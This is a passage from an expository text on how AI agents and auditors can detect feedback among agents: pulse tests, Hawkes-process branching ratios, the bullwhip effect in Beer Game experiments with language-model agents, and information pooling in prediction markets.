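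Stronger and longer pulses detect more, but they also disturb the system more. Halving the pulse size made the detector less accurate. Each burst sends about 0.04 × *μ* × the cycle length in extra data, where *μ* is the link's capacity. On the 96-megabit-per-second link, that is about 0.8 megabits at 5 cycles a second and 1.9 megabits at 2 cycles a second. All of this extra data can end up in the queue that the sender is trying to keep short.

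A purchasing agent could test the index in much the same way. Suppose it keeps its estimate at 50 except for a pulse, a single round in which the estimate is 55. The agent's own estimate contributes 0.16 to the feedback strength, so the next reading is 0.8 higher. If its four peers ignore the index, the reading then returns to 50. If they copy it, the following readings are 0.51 and 0.33 above 50, and the rise keeps fading. The first rise therefore measures the agent's own influence, and the later ones measure its peers' reactions. Random movements in the index slow the test because the agent has to average over repeated pulses. If these movements are typically 2 units, it needs about 25 pulses to bring the standard error down to half the first rise. With pulses half as large, it needs about 100.

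#### Several agents pulsing at once

If all five purchasing agents raise their estimates by 5 in the same round, the index rises by 4. Each agent concludes that its own influence is 0.8, five times the true figure. Copies that run the same test on the same schedule would make this mistake.

Goyal and colleagues had to solve this problem for several Nimbus senders sharing one link. If all of them pulsed at 5 cycles a second, each would detect that frequency in the others' traffic and classify the traffic as elastic. They would then all compete for capacity and lengthen the queue, even with no elastic traffic present. Giving each sender its own frequency works only for a few senders, because the number of distinguishable frequencies is limited.

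Their solution, which requires no messages between senders, is to have one sender pulse while the others watch. A sender that detects no pulse starts pulsing with a small probability that increases with the traffic it carries. The watchers smooth out fast changes in their own sending so that the pulser will not mistake them for elastic traffic. They also copy the pulser's decision, which they read from its frequency. It pulses at 5 cycles a second when competing and at 6 when holding delays down. If a pulser finds more variation than its own pulse can explain, it infers that there is another pulser and stops pulsing with a fixed probability. In a test, four senders shared the link equally and kept delays low most of the time, although at times one of them wrongly switched to competing.

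When purchasing agents can communicate, an easier option is for an operator to give each one its own random schedule of pulses and record all the schedules, so that nobody mistakes one agent's pulse for another's response.

### Counting triggered events

An auditor who cannot experiment on a market may still have a precise record of when each trade or price change occurred. The Hawkes process is a statistical model for splitting such a record into events that arrive from outside and events that earlier events set off. It gives the expected number of events per second at time *t* as

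*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

where *μ* is the rate of outside events and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times *tᵢ*. Each event raises the rate for a while, and the function *φ*, called the kernel, describes how much and for how long. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio *n*, which is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly.

If *n* is 0.7, an outside event triggers 0.7 events on average, these trigger 0.7² = 0.49 more, and so on. The total is *n*/(1 − *n*), or about 2.3 triggered events for each outside event. Triggered events are then 2.3 of every 3.3 events, which is again 70%. The purchasing agents went from 10 to 50 through the same kind of sum. At *n* = 1, called the critical value, the total has no limit.

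Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They counted each change in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, as an event. They estimated *n* in windows of 10 to 30 minutes and found that it rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a downgrade of Greek government debt, *n* stayed in its normal range. In the "flash crash" of 6 May, when automated traders amplified the effect of a large order, *n* rose from about 0.72 to 0.95.

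#### The dispute over the estimates

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found *n* close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of an event fades exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues let it fade much more slowly and fitted their model to two months of data at a time. They then simulated markets in which *n* was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the earlier method to the simulated data, it gave values below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original result. In this account, the earlier estimates rose because more of the feedback was happening within half an hour, where that method could detect it, while the total amount of feedback stayed the same.

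Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long records create the opposite error. When they fitted the model to simulated, purely random events whose rate changed from time to time, it gave an *n* close to 1, although the true *n* was 0.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate *n* by counting the events in many windows of equal length:

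*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts)

For purely random events with a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and *n* is 0. If events are still purely random but average 80 per window on quiet days and 120 on busy days, with equally many of each, the mean is 100 and the variance is 500, so the formula gives *n* = 0.55. With windows ten times as long, it gives 0.84. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that their estimate for the S&P futures approached 1 as they lengthened the windows, but the same happens in this example, which has no feedback. They wrote that the market is critical only if the Hawkes model describes it exactly, which they did not assume.

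Later work has mostly shown that the answer depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, fitted eight kernels to hourly records of trades between euros and dollars. The average *n* ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. The best kernels passed statistical tests on an hour or a day of data, but none passed on two consecutive days. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) reports that *n* comes out too high unless the outside rate can vary over a few tens of minutes. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reviews the dispute and cites work that fitted several months of financial data with a varying outside rate and rejected criticality. The dispute continues in other markets. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday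 Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) puts an electricity market close to critical in both normal and stressed conditions.

The way an exchange records events can also create false feedback. Lee (2026) re-examined eight heavily traded American stocks in *Event definition and the branching ratio*. A central feed combines quotes that arrive at slightly different times from more than a dozen exchanges, so when a price rises by one cent, the feed often shows it rising by half a cent and then by another half less than a millisecond later. In the stocks Lee studied, about half the recorded changes came from these brief intermediate states. A Hawkes model can fit two events this close together only by treating the first as the trigger of the second. Lee estimates that the raw *n* is about 0.5 plus half the real value, so a market with a real *n* of 0.2 would appear to have 0.6.

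Even after cleaning the data, Lee could not determine the total *n*, because a lower outside rate with more triggering fitted about as well as a higher rate with less. Two theoretical papers suggest that this difficulty is fundamental. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds that short-run reactions can be estimated from a finite record much more accurately than the total. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) proves that, for a class of nearly critical processes, an analyst with enough data can learn the rate of outside events but not how far *n* is from 1. Lee recommends reporting how much triggering occurs within one second and within ten seconds. An auditor of AI agents can do the same, using periods that suit the agents' reaction times, and should not use an estimate of total *n* as a safety margin.

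#### Triggered does not mean mistaken

A high branching ratio does not show that agents are misreading one another. One trader may split a large order into many small ones. Another may buy because a peer's trade revealed real news, as the purchasing agent's cut to 30 did. A Hawkes model counts all of these as triggered events. It may also count events that only share a common cause. If ten agents read the same announcement and react at different speeds, the fastest will seem to have triggered the rest. Lee therefore describes the model's "excitation" as predictive and not causal, meaning that later events in the record are more likely after an event, whether or not it caused them.

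In a supply chain, an auditor who also knows customer demand can split the variance of orders into a part due to demand and a part due to the agents' decisions. Written reports are harder to test, because an auditor cannot tell from their content alone whether they trace back to the same source.

### Changing the consequences of an action

A pulse can show that something responds, but not whether it is an agent. Elastic internet traffic, for example, responds through a fixed mechanism, in which acknowledgements set the timing of its packets. An auditor who has measured that mechanism can expect the same response next month, but an agent may respond differently once it learns that circumstances have changed.

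One way to tell whether a signal comes from outside or from the agents is the criterion in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right to look for cheese. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns this and switches meets the criterion.

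The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter alters the ice for a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse will go right as before, and the trial won't show whether it could have adapted. The result also depends on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater keeps following its old rule, so it is not an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally would not adapt either, although its training process would. A language-model agent with fixed weights may still adapt through its memory, so an auditor should test it with the memory it will have when deployed.

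An auditor could use this criterion to test whether a purchasing agent is naive. The auditor would run the agent in two simulations, one in which its orders raise the index and one in which they don't, and give it enough information or practice to learn which is which. An agent that allows for its own influence will discount the index in the first simulation but not in the second. A naive agent will follow the same rule in both, but so will an agent that never noticed the difference. The auditor should therefore also check whether the agent can describe or predict the effect of its orders.

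### Testing against fixed and responsive markets

Developers often test a trading agent by replaying historical prices. These prices cannot react to the agent's orders, so the test shows how well it forecasts but not how it performs when its own orders move prices. To test that, they need a second environment in which prices respond.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, built EvoPathBench, a benchmark for agents that update their own memories or written skills as they gain experience. It has two versions of a market. In one, the price follows a path that the agent cannot affect, and the agent's orders change only its own cash and holdings. In the other, the agent trades against five programs with fixed rules, including one that trades on the asset's underlying value, one that follows price trends and one that trades against them. Excess buying raises the price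 in this version, and the effect fades over later rounds. The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of five trading episodes, split evenly between the two versions.

Two of its results are relevant to running such a comparison. First, agents that had learned to do well in familiar conditions often did worse elsewhere. Agents using one learning method, SkillOpt, beat a non-learning baseline by 0.763 points on new episodes similar to those they had learned from. When the researchers changed the opponents or the way the agents saw the market, the agents fell 0.273 points below the baseline. Results against one set of opponents may therefore be a poor guide to results against another. Second, results varied between runs of the same episode. With one fixed set of learned skills, an agent beat the baseline in 43 of 50 runs and lost to it in seven, so comparing a single fixed run with a single responsive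 run could easily mislead.

If a developer tests a naive purchasing agent by replaying a constant index of 10, the agent estimates 10 and passes. In a simulation where the index starts from the same outside demand but responds to the agents' purchases, the estimate settles at 11.9 with one copy of the agent, 14.7 with two, 19.2 with three and 27.8 with four. A developer who tested only one copy would see an error of 19%, compared with 400% for all five.

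The developer can also use the small runs to estimate how many copies the system can hold. For these agents, 1 divided by the resting level falls by 0.016 with each extra copy, from 0.084 with one to 0.068 with two and 0.052 with three. At that rate it would reach zero at 6.25 copies, which agrees with the limit of six calculated earlier from the known feedback strength. The decline is steady only if each copy adds the same amount of feedback and follows the same rule throughout. Language-model agents may not, so a developer should also run the full number planned for deployment, and a few more. EvoPathBench's five programs can't replace these copies, because they don't learn and don't share the tested agent's habits.

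Replayed data has another weakness if other agents were already active when it was recorded. The replay cannot respond to the new agent, but it still contains the earlier agents' reactions to one another. An agent that learns from it may mistake those reactions for outside demand.

### Choosing a test

The tests differ mainly in how much control they require. An auditor with only a log can look for triggered events, an operator of a live system can add pulses, and a developer with a simulator can change the rules of the market.

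| Test | What it needs | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing time-stamped records | Logs of the signal and of each agent's actions | Which events came first, and which agents move together | Shared models, shared news and persistent outside conditions all look like influence |
| Tracing indirect connections | A map of who observes whom, with gaps in it | Influence that passes from one agent to another through a third | Hidden links between agents, or news that reaches several of them at once |
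| Pulsing an action | Control of one agent, a known schedule and enough repetitions | The agent's effect on the signal and its peers' reactions | Misses slow reactions; agents that pulse together mistake one another's pulses for responses |
| Fitting a Hawkes process | Exact times of many events | How far past events help to predict later ones over a chosen period | Changes in the outside rate and recording errors raise *n*; short windows lower it |
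| Changing the consequences of actions | A simulator, and time for the agent to learn | Whether the system adapts its policy to the effects of its actions | An agent that is unaware of the change looks like a fixed mechanism |
| Comparing fixed and responsive markets | A simulator with a realistic response, and repeated runs | Errors that appear only when the agent moves the signal | Simulated opponents may differ from real peers; replayed data may contain earlier agents' reactions |
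| Varying the number of copies | A responsive simulator and several copies of the agent | How feedback grows with deployment, and roughly where the system stops settling | Results from a few copies may not extend to many if the agents change their behaviour |

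## Ordering stock when the only demand signal is another agent's order

A wholesaler sees what retailers order but rarely what shoppers buy. A retailer may order more because sales have risen, because it wants a bigger reserve, or because its last delivery is late. Its order therefore reflects both its own decisions and customer demand. A wholesaler that mistakes the whole order for customer demand will order the wrong amount from its own supplier, which may see only that order.

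The bullwhip effect is the increase in order variability at each step up a supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives examples from two companies. Procter & Gamble found that distributors' diaper orders swung in ways that consumer demand could not explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders varied more than customer demand, and orders to the company's chip-making division varied even more.

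### The Beer Game

The Beer Game that Sterman studied puts a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a line. Each week a player receives a delivery, ships what it can to the next player downstream, and decides how much to order from upstream. The players cannot talk to one another, so everyone above the retailer learns about customers only from the orders that arrive. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a version in which an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00.

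Suppose customers have been buying 4 cases of beer a week and start buying 8. The retailer has to order 8 to replace what it sold. If it expects to sell 8 every week, it also needs 4 more cases on the way for each of the three weeks between ordering and receiving, so it adds 12 and orders 20. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 20 and cannot tell that 12 of the 20 are a one-off adjustment. If it expects orders of 20 a week from now on, the same reasoning leads it to order 68, and the distributor then orders 260. The retailer's next order is only 8 cases. By then the wholesaler has far too much beer on the way, so it stops ordering.

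A player's own shortage can also cause a rise in the demand it sees. When the wholesaler runs out of stock, the retailer's unfilled orders pile up, and the retailer may order more from the wholesaler to catch up.

### How much forecasting amplifies orders

The players in this example overreact because each bases its forecast on a single order. In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) worked out what happens when a retailer averages several weeks of sales instead. They also set out the calculation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

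Each week the retailer orders enough to bring its stock, including stock on order, up to a target. The target is the lead time *L* multiplied by average sales over the last *p* weeks. The order therefore replaces last week's sales and adds any change in the target. When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out, so the target changes by *L*/*p* times the difference between them:

order = newest sales + (*L*/*p*) × (newest sales − oldest sales)

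If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is a lower bound, because a retailer that also adjusts a safety reserve as its forecast errors change will amplify at least this much.

With a lead time of 2 weeks and a 5-week average, the ratio is 2.12. If customers buy 10 extra cases in one week, the retailer orders 14 extra. Five weeks later, when that week drops out of the average, the retailer orders 4 fewer than usual.

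The wholesaler applies the same rule to the retailer's orders, and the distributor to the wholesaler's, so the bound multiplies at each stage. If every stage can see customers' purchases and uses them to forecast, the lead times add up instead, and the distributor's ratio is the same as for a single stage with a lead time of 6.

| Stage | Variance ratio without shared demand data (at least) | Variance ratio with shared demand data |
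|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

The middle column understates the difference. Following the simple rule exactly through three stages without shared data gives a ratio of about 13.5, because the retailer's orders are no longer independent from week to week.

Sharing data reduces the effect but does not remove it. A distributor with shared data no longer forecasts from the wholesaler's orders, but it still has to fill them, and they include every change that the retailer and wholesaler have made to their targets. In the example of 10 extra sales, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor order 14, 18 and 22 extra cases with shared data, compared with 14, 19.6 and 27.4 without it.

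A longer average lowers the ratio more. With 20 weeks of data instead of 5, the distributor's ratio falls to 1.78 with sharing, and the bound without sharing falls to 1.82. The same damping steadied the cobweb market, but an agent that averages 20 weeks of data takes 20 weeks to adjust fully to a real change in sales. Chen and colleagues also show that a retailer that looks for a trend in trendless demand will place more variable orders than one that doesn't, because it keeps revising its estimate of an extra number.

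### Rational agents or mistaken ones

Nobody in this model forgets an order or panics, which raises the question of how much of the bullwhip effect is a mistake at all. Lee and colleagues argue that rational companies will produce it. They begin with an ideal case in which demand is stable and needs no forecasting, the supplier never runs out, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. The best policy is then to keep a constant target, so each order equals the last period's sales and nothing is amplified. Dropping any of these conditions gives a cause of the bullwhip effect:

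- If demand shifts over time, a retailer treats high sales as a sign of more to come and raises its target.
- If buyers expect a shortage, they inflate their orders to secure a bigger share of what there is.
- If each order has a fixed cost, buyers save up their needs and order in batches, so the supplier sees one large order and then none for a while.
- If prices vary, buyers stock up when the product is cheap.

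For the first cause, they prove that orders vary more than sales even if the retailer knows exactly how demand behaves. Suppose half of each period's departure from average demand carries over to the next period, where a random shock is added. The retailer's best orders then have 1.75 times the variance of sales if deliveries are immediate, and 2.64 times if deliveries take two periods. The retailer has made no error, but a supplier that mistakes these orders for sales will overestimate how much demand varies.

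Sterman blamed the swings in Beer Game orders on the players, who misjudged delays and neglected beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues accept that this is part of what happens, but they point out that the players don't know how customers will behave, so it is reasonable for them to treat a jump in orders as news about demand. If Sterman is right, better decision-makers will reduce the swings even with the same information. If Lee and colleagues are right, better decision-makers will not help much, and companies should change the information, prices and ordering terms that the decision-makers face.

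An experiment can separate the two explanations by removing all four causes. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) did this with human players in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, so the players had no shifting customer demand to forecast. The bullwhip effect remained. The working-paper version reports that extra stock reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and that players still gave too little weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received.

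This supports Sterman but does not refute Lee and colleagues. Croson and colleagues also describe coordination risk, which arises when a group's result depends on everyone's decisions and players are unsure what rules the others follow. A wholesaler may know that customers always buy 4 cases and still not know what the retailer will order. If the retailer orders erratically, the wholesaler has good reason to forecast its orders and hold more stock. One player's mistake can then set off the rational amplification that Lee and colleagues describe, even when customer demand never changes.

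### Language models that know what customers want

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar test on language models. Customer demand each week was a random whole number from 0 to 8, drawn from a known distribution that never changed, so an agent had no reason to revise its forecast of customer demand. The four agents were based on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, or on the stronger reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. The researchers ran each configuration 32 times, for 20 simulated weeks per run.

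All four models produced a bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues report that order variance increased by 82% for DeepSeek-V3, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for both GPT models, so better reasoning hardly changed the amplification. It did lower the overall variance, as this table of median order variances shows. If every agent had kept a constant target, the variance of orders would have equaled that of customer demand, which is 6.7.

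| Players | Median order variance, no sharing | Median order variance, stock levels shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first study | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second study | 30.9 | 19.8 |

To find out why, the researchers regressed each agent's orders on its stock, its outstanding orders and several other quantities. An agent that fully accounted for its outstanding orders would cut its next order by the same amount for a case already on order as for a case in the warehouse. In every configuration, the agents cut their orders by less for a case on order, as Sterman's players had. The regression can't show how much of the amplification this caused.

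Jiang and colleagues also put one stronger agent in a team with three weaker ones. When the stronger agent was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total costs. It moderately improved stability only when it was the retailer, where it could see customer demand. An operator who upgrades a single upstream agent and checks only that agent's costs would therefore think the upgrade had helped, even though the chain's total costs had risen.

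*Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, contains the same table of results. The two publications share a source, so anyone collecting evidence should count them as one experiment.

### Costs against student teams

Long and colleagues used the game's traditional demand pattern, in which demand rises once, from 4 cases a week to 8, after the fourth week. They ran each team of identical agents 30 times, with each run lasting 25 game weeks. A team's runs differed only in the randomness of the models' answers.

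| Agents | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The paper's best-known result is that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of Georgia Tech students. That figure comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which Qwen agents with a budget cap and shared demand data had an average cost of 652, compared with 3,207 for the students. (The model is named Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the table of 20-week results.) A few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The median of the 11 teams was 1,735, which makes the saving 62%. GPT-5 mini without any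 help had a cost of 2,142, a third less than the students' average but 23% more than their median.

The 25-week game gave similar results, though only six student teams remained after the researchers excluded an extreme one. Their costs ranged from 1,583 to 14,755, with a median of 3,528. Qwen's average cost was almost the same as the best team's, while GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick had averages above the students' median. A few bad runs may also have raised the agents' averages, so these comparisons are imprecise. They still suggest that the best agents did far better than a typical student team, and that the others mostly avoided costs as high as those of the worst teams.

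An earlier article by the same group, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, suggests why the models differ. Newer reasoning models often adopted a policy of ordering up to a target, whereas older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. In Chen and colleagues' model, this policy amplifies orders only when the agent keeps changing the target.

### Budget caps and shared demand

Long and colleagues tried two simple aids in the 20-week game. One was a budget that capped an agent's orders, and the other was a central program that showed all four agents what customers were buying that week but made no decisions for them.

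| Model | Cost change with a budget cap | Cost change with shared demand | Cost change with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% | −25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −41% | −25% | −49% |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3% | −7% | −10% |

A cap limits panic orders, whatever prompted them. For Qwen it made little difference to the average in this game, but in the 25-week game it lowered the average by 22% and the worst result by 45%. The limit is difficult to choose. In the longer game the researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A company does not know next year's demand and uses the agents partly to estimate it.

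When the central program added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, the cost for GPT-4o mini fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than when they saw only the current week's demand. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted these models, but they did not test the cause. Another possibility is that the volatility analysis led agents to keep revising their targets, which would amplify orders in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

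Information about stock levels has had mixed results. Long and colleagues found that it helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the median order variance for all four models. The two experiments differ in models, instructions and measures, so we can't be sure why the results differ. One reason may be that Jiang and colleagues' agents already knew how customers behaved and lacked only information about their peers, while upstream agents in Long and colleagues' experiment had no direct view of customers.

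*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also shared information about partners, using older models. It measured the bullwhip effect as the standard deviation of demand at one stage divided by that at the stage below. For Qwen-2.5-72B, sharing reduced two of these ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell close to zero because the agents had begun to copy their partners' actions, not because they had learned to manage stock, and an auditor who looked only for a low ratio would have missed this.

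In *AIM-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best in a task where a single agent decides how much stock to buy for one selling period. But in the Beer Game it had the highest bullwhip ratios of the five models, at 19.2 and 28.6. Its skill in the single-agent test, where demand came from outside, evidently did not carry over to responding to other agents' orders.

The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different models. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with the more specific goal of minimising a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders. This lowered costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini. They describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but in their table costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen.

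The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from the summer of 2025, so all of them are old by late 2026. Current models may well place better orders. But moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 lowered order variance without lowering its growth along the chain, so an operator should measure both the variance and its growth.

### Separating customers' variation from agents' variation

Orders can vary because customers' purchases vary or because agents respond differently to the same purchases. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity. If *q* is an agent's order in a given week and *D* is the history of customer demand, then

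Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how much the agent's average order changes from one demand history to another. The second, the decision-driven part, measures how much its orders differ between runs with the same history.

Suppose quiet and busy seasons are equally likely. In quiet seasons the factory orders 8 or 12 cases with equal probability, and in busy ones 14 or 26. The averages are 10 and 20, so the demand-driven part of the variance in orders is 25. The variances within the seasons are 4 and 36, so the decision-driven part is their average, 20. Someone who knew customer demand perfectly could explain only 25 of the total variance of 45.

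An auditor with a simulator can measure the second part by replaying one demand history many times. Long and colleagues did this with customers who bought 4 cases every week, which makes the demand-driven part zero. The Qwen agents' orders still varied between runs, a little at the retailer, more at each stage upstream, and more as the weeks went by.

An agent can contribute to "decision-driven" variation without being at fault. The retailer could see steady demand of 4, but the wholesaler saw only the retailer's orders, so even a sensible wholesaler would have responded to some of the retailer's random changes. The measure shows that the variation began with the agents, but an auditor has to examine each agent to find out which ones introduced it.

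A simplified model in the same paper explains why small differences grow. Each agent sets a target from a smoothed forecast, and a random error with variance *σ*² enters the target each week. If the target is one case too high this week, the agent orders one case too many. When the error disappears next week, it orders one too few. The error thus affects two orders, and contributes at least 2*σ*² to their variance. Each stage upstream multiplies the variance it receives by at least

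*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

where *λ* is the weight on the latest order in the forecast and *θ* is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. With *λ* = 0.2, *θ* = 3 and an error variance of 1 at every stage, *Γ* is 2.6. The order variances from retailer to factory are then at least 2, 7.2, 20.7 and 55.9, even with constant customer demand. If the agents smoothed their forecasts so heavily that *Γ* was almost 1, the figures would still be about 2, 4, 6 and 8, because each agent adds an error of its own.

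### Why voting did not help

If a model gives different answers to the same question, a common remedy is to ask it many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the models lack a stable policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting stock on the way. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the samples share. But shared errors alone don't explain why orders differed between runs, since an agent that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders in every run. Some randomness must have remained after the vote, which can happen when a model has no clear favourite. If it is equally likely to answer 8 or 16, the winner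 of a vote among 100 samples is still close to a coin toss.

The supply chain then amplifies any remaining error. An agent that orders 16 instead of 8 in week 5 has different stock in week 8, and so faces a different ordering decision from then on. In the simplified model, halving the error variance at every stage halves the variance of the factory's orders but does not change *Γ*, so the remaining error grows as quickly as before.

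### Training on the results of whole games

Long and colleagues had more success when they trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself. Using group relative policy optimization, they ran a group of games and compared what happened after each decision with what happened after the same role's decision in the same week of the other games. The training then made the model more likely to choose the decisions that led to lower costs. The training games used randomly generated demand. The test used the traditional demand pattern, with a separate copy of the trained model in each role, seeing only local information.

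Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and cost in the worst of 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. Orders became nearly the same from run to run. The trained agents had no budget cap, but none ordered as many as 100 cases in any week. Adding a cap improved results only slightly further.

These figures come from the best of the four versions the researchers tried, which rewarded each decision according to the agent's own later costs, not the costs of the whole chain. The researchers present this as training on system-wide results, but it was system-wide only in that all four roles trained a single model, so it learned from decisions at every stage.

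Training a separate model for each role on its own costs instead made the agents do worse than no training. Since both versions rewarded agents based on their own costs, pooled experience may have mattered more than a shared goal, but the paper does not test these factors separately. In the tests, a trained agent's suppliers and customers were copies of itself, so the paper also does not show how it would behave with unfamiliar peers. A company whose suppliers use other agents cannot assume the same gains.

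### What to share, cap and train

Operators should give every agent the customers' current purchases, kept separate from other agents' orders. They should add histories, forecasts and stock levels only if a trial with their own model shows a benefit. To check whether the agents use the demand data, an auditor can compare the variance of orders at successive stages. In Chen and colleagues' model with shared data, variance still grows at each stage, but by a smaller factor each time (1.83 from retailer to wholesaler, then 1.62, then 1.48). If the factor does not fall, the agents are probably still forecasting from one another's orders. If the variance drops almost to zero while customers' purchases change, the agents may be copying one another.

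If the operator cannot retrain a model, the easiest protection is a cap on spending or order size. The operator should base the cap on customers' purchases, because the orders agents receive already contain the swings it is meant to limit. The cap is too loose if the worst of many runs costs as much as it did without a cap. It is too tight if agents keep ordering the maximum while unfilled orders grow. A lasting rise in demand after the cap was set would produce the same pattern.

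Training makes sense where one operator controls the whole chain, or where companies will pool their records. It should cover every role and many demand patterns. To test it, the operator can replay one demand history 30 times and compare the factory's orders in the last weeks, where small differences have had the most time and the most stages to grow. If those orders still differ widely between runs, the training has failed, even if average costs have fallen. Before connecting the agent to a real supplier, the operator should also repeat the test with other models in the neighbouring roles.

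## Reading prices and trading volumes that other agents have moved

Unlike a wholesaler, who knows that its orders came from retailers, a trader who sees a price fall on an exchange usually doesn't know who sold or why. The seller may have learned something about the asset, may need cash, or may be reacting to an earlier fall in the price. Yet the trader can't ignore the price, because it may be the only sign of what other traders know.

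### How a price can pool what traders know

Galanis ran prediction markets that show how one trader can infer what another knows from a trade. In each market, three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three facts, each as likely to be true as false. A share paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if no. The traders took turns trading with an automated market maker. Under its pricing formula, a trader who thinks only about the current turn does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of yes.

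In the easiest version, the answer was yes if at least two of three facts were true, and each trader knew whether one of them was. All three were true. Knowing that its own fact was true, the first trader had a 3/4 chance that at least one of the others was too, so its best move was to set the price at 0.75. If its fact had been false, it would have chosen 0.25. The second trader could therefore tell from the price that the first trader's fact was true, combine this with its own fact, and move the price to 1.

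In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if exactly two of the facts A, B and C were true, and each trader knew two of these facts. Again all three were true, so the answer was no. Perfect reasoners would have found it as follows.

1. The first trader knows that B and C are true but not whether A is, so it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been false, it would have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. The others can infer that at least one of B and C is true.
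2. The second trader knows that A and C are true but not whether B is, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, it would have inferred that B was true, and so would have known the answer. The third trader can infer that C is true.
3. The third trader already knows that A and B are true. It now knows all three facts and moves the price to 0.

The price does not change on the second turn, but the third trader learns the fact it lacked from that turn. An agent that looked only for price changes would miss this fact. To interpret a peer's action correctly, an agent has to know what the peer would have done with different information.

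This was too hard for most of the AI traders. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the correct value.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January 2026 | Four teams of newer models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Second | 86.8% | 100% |
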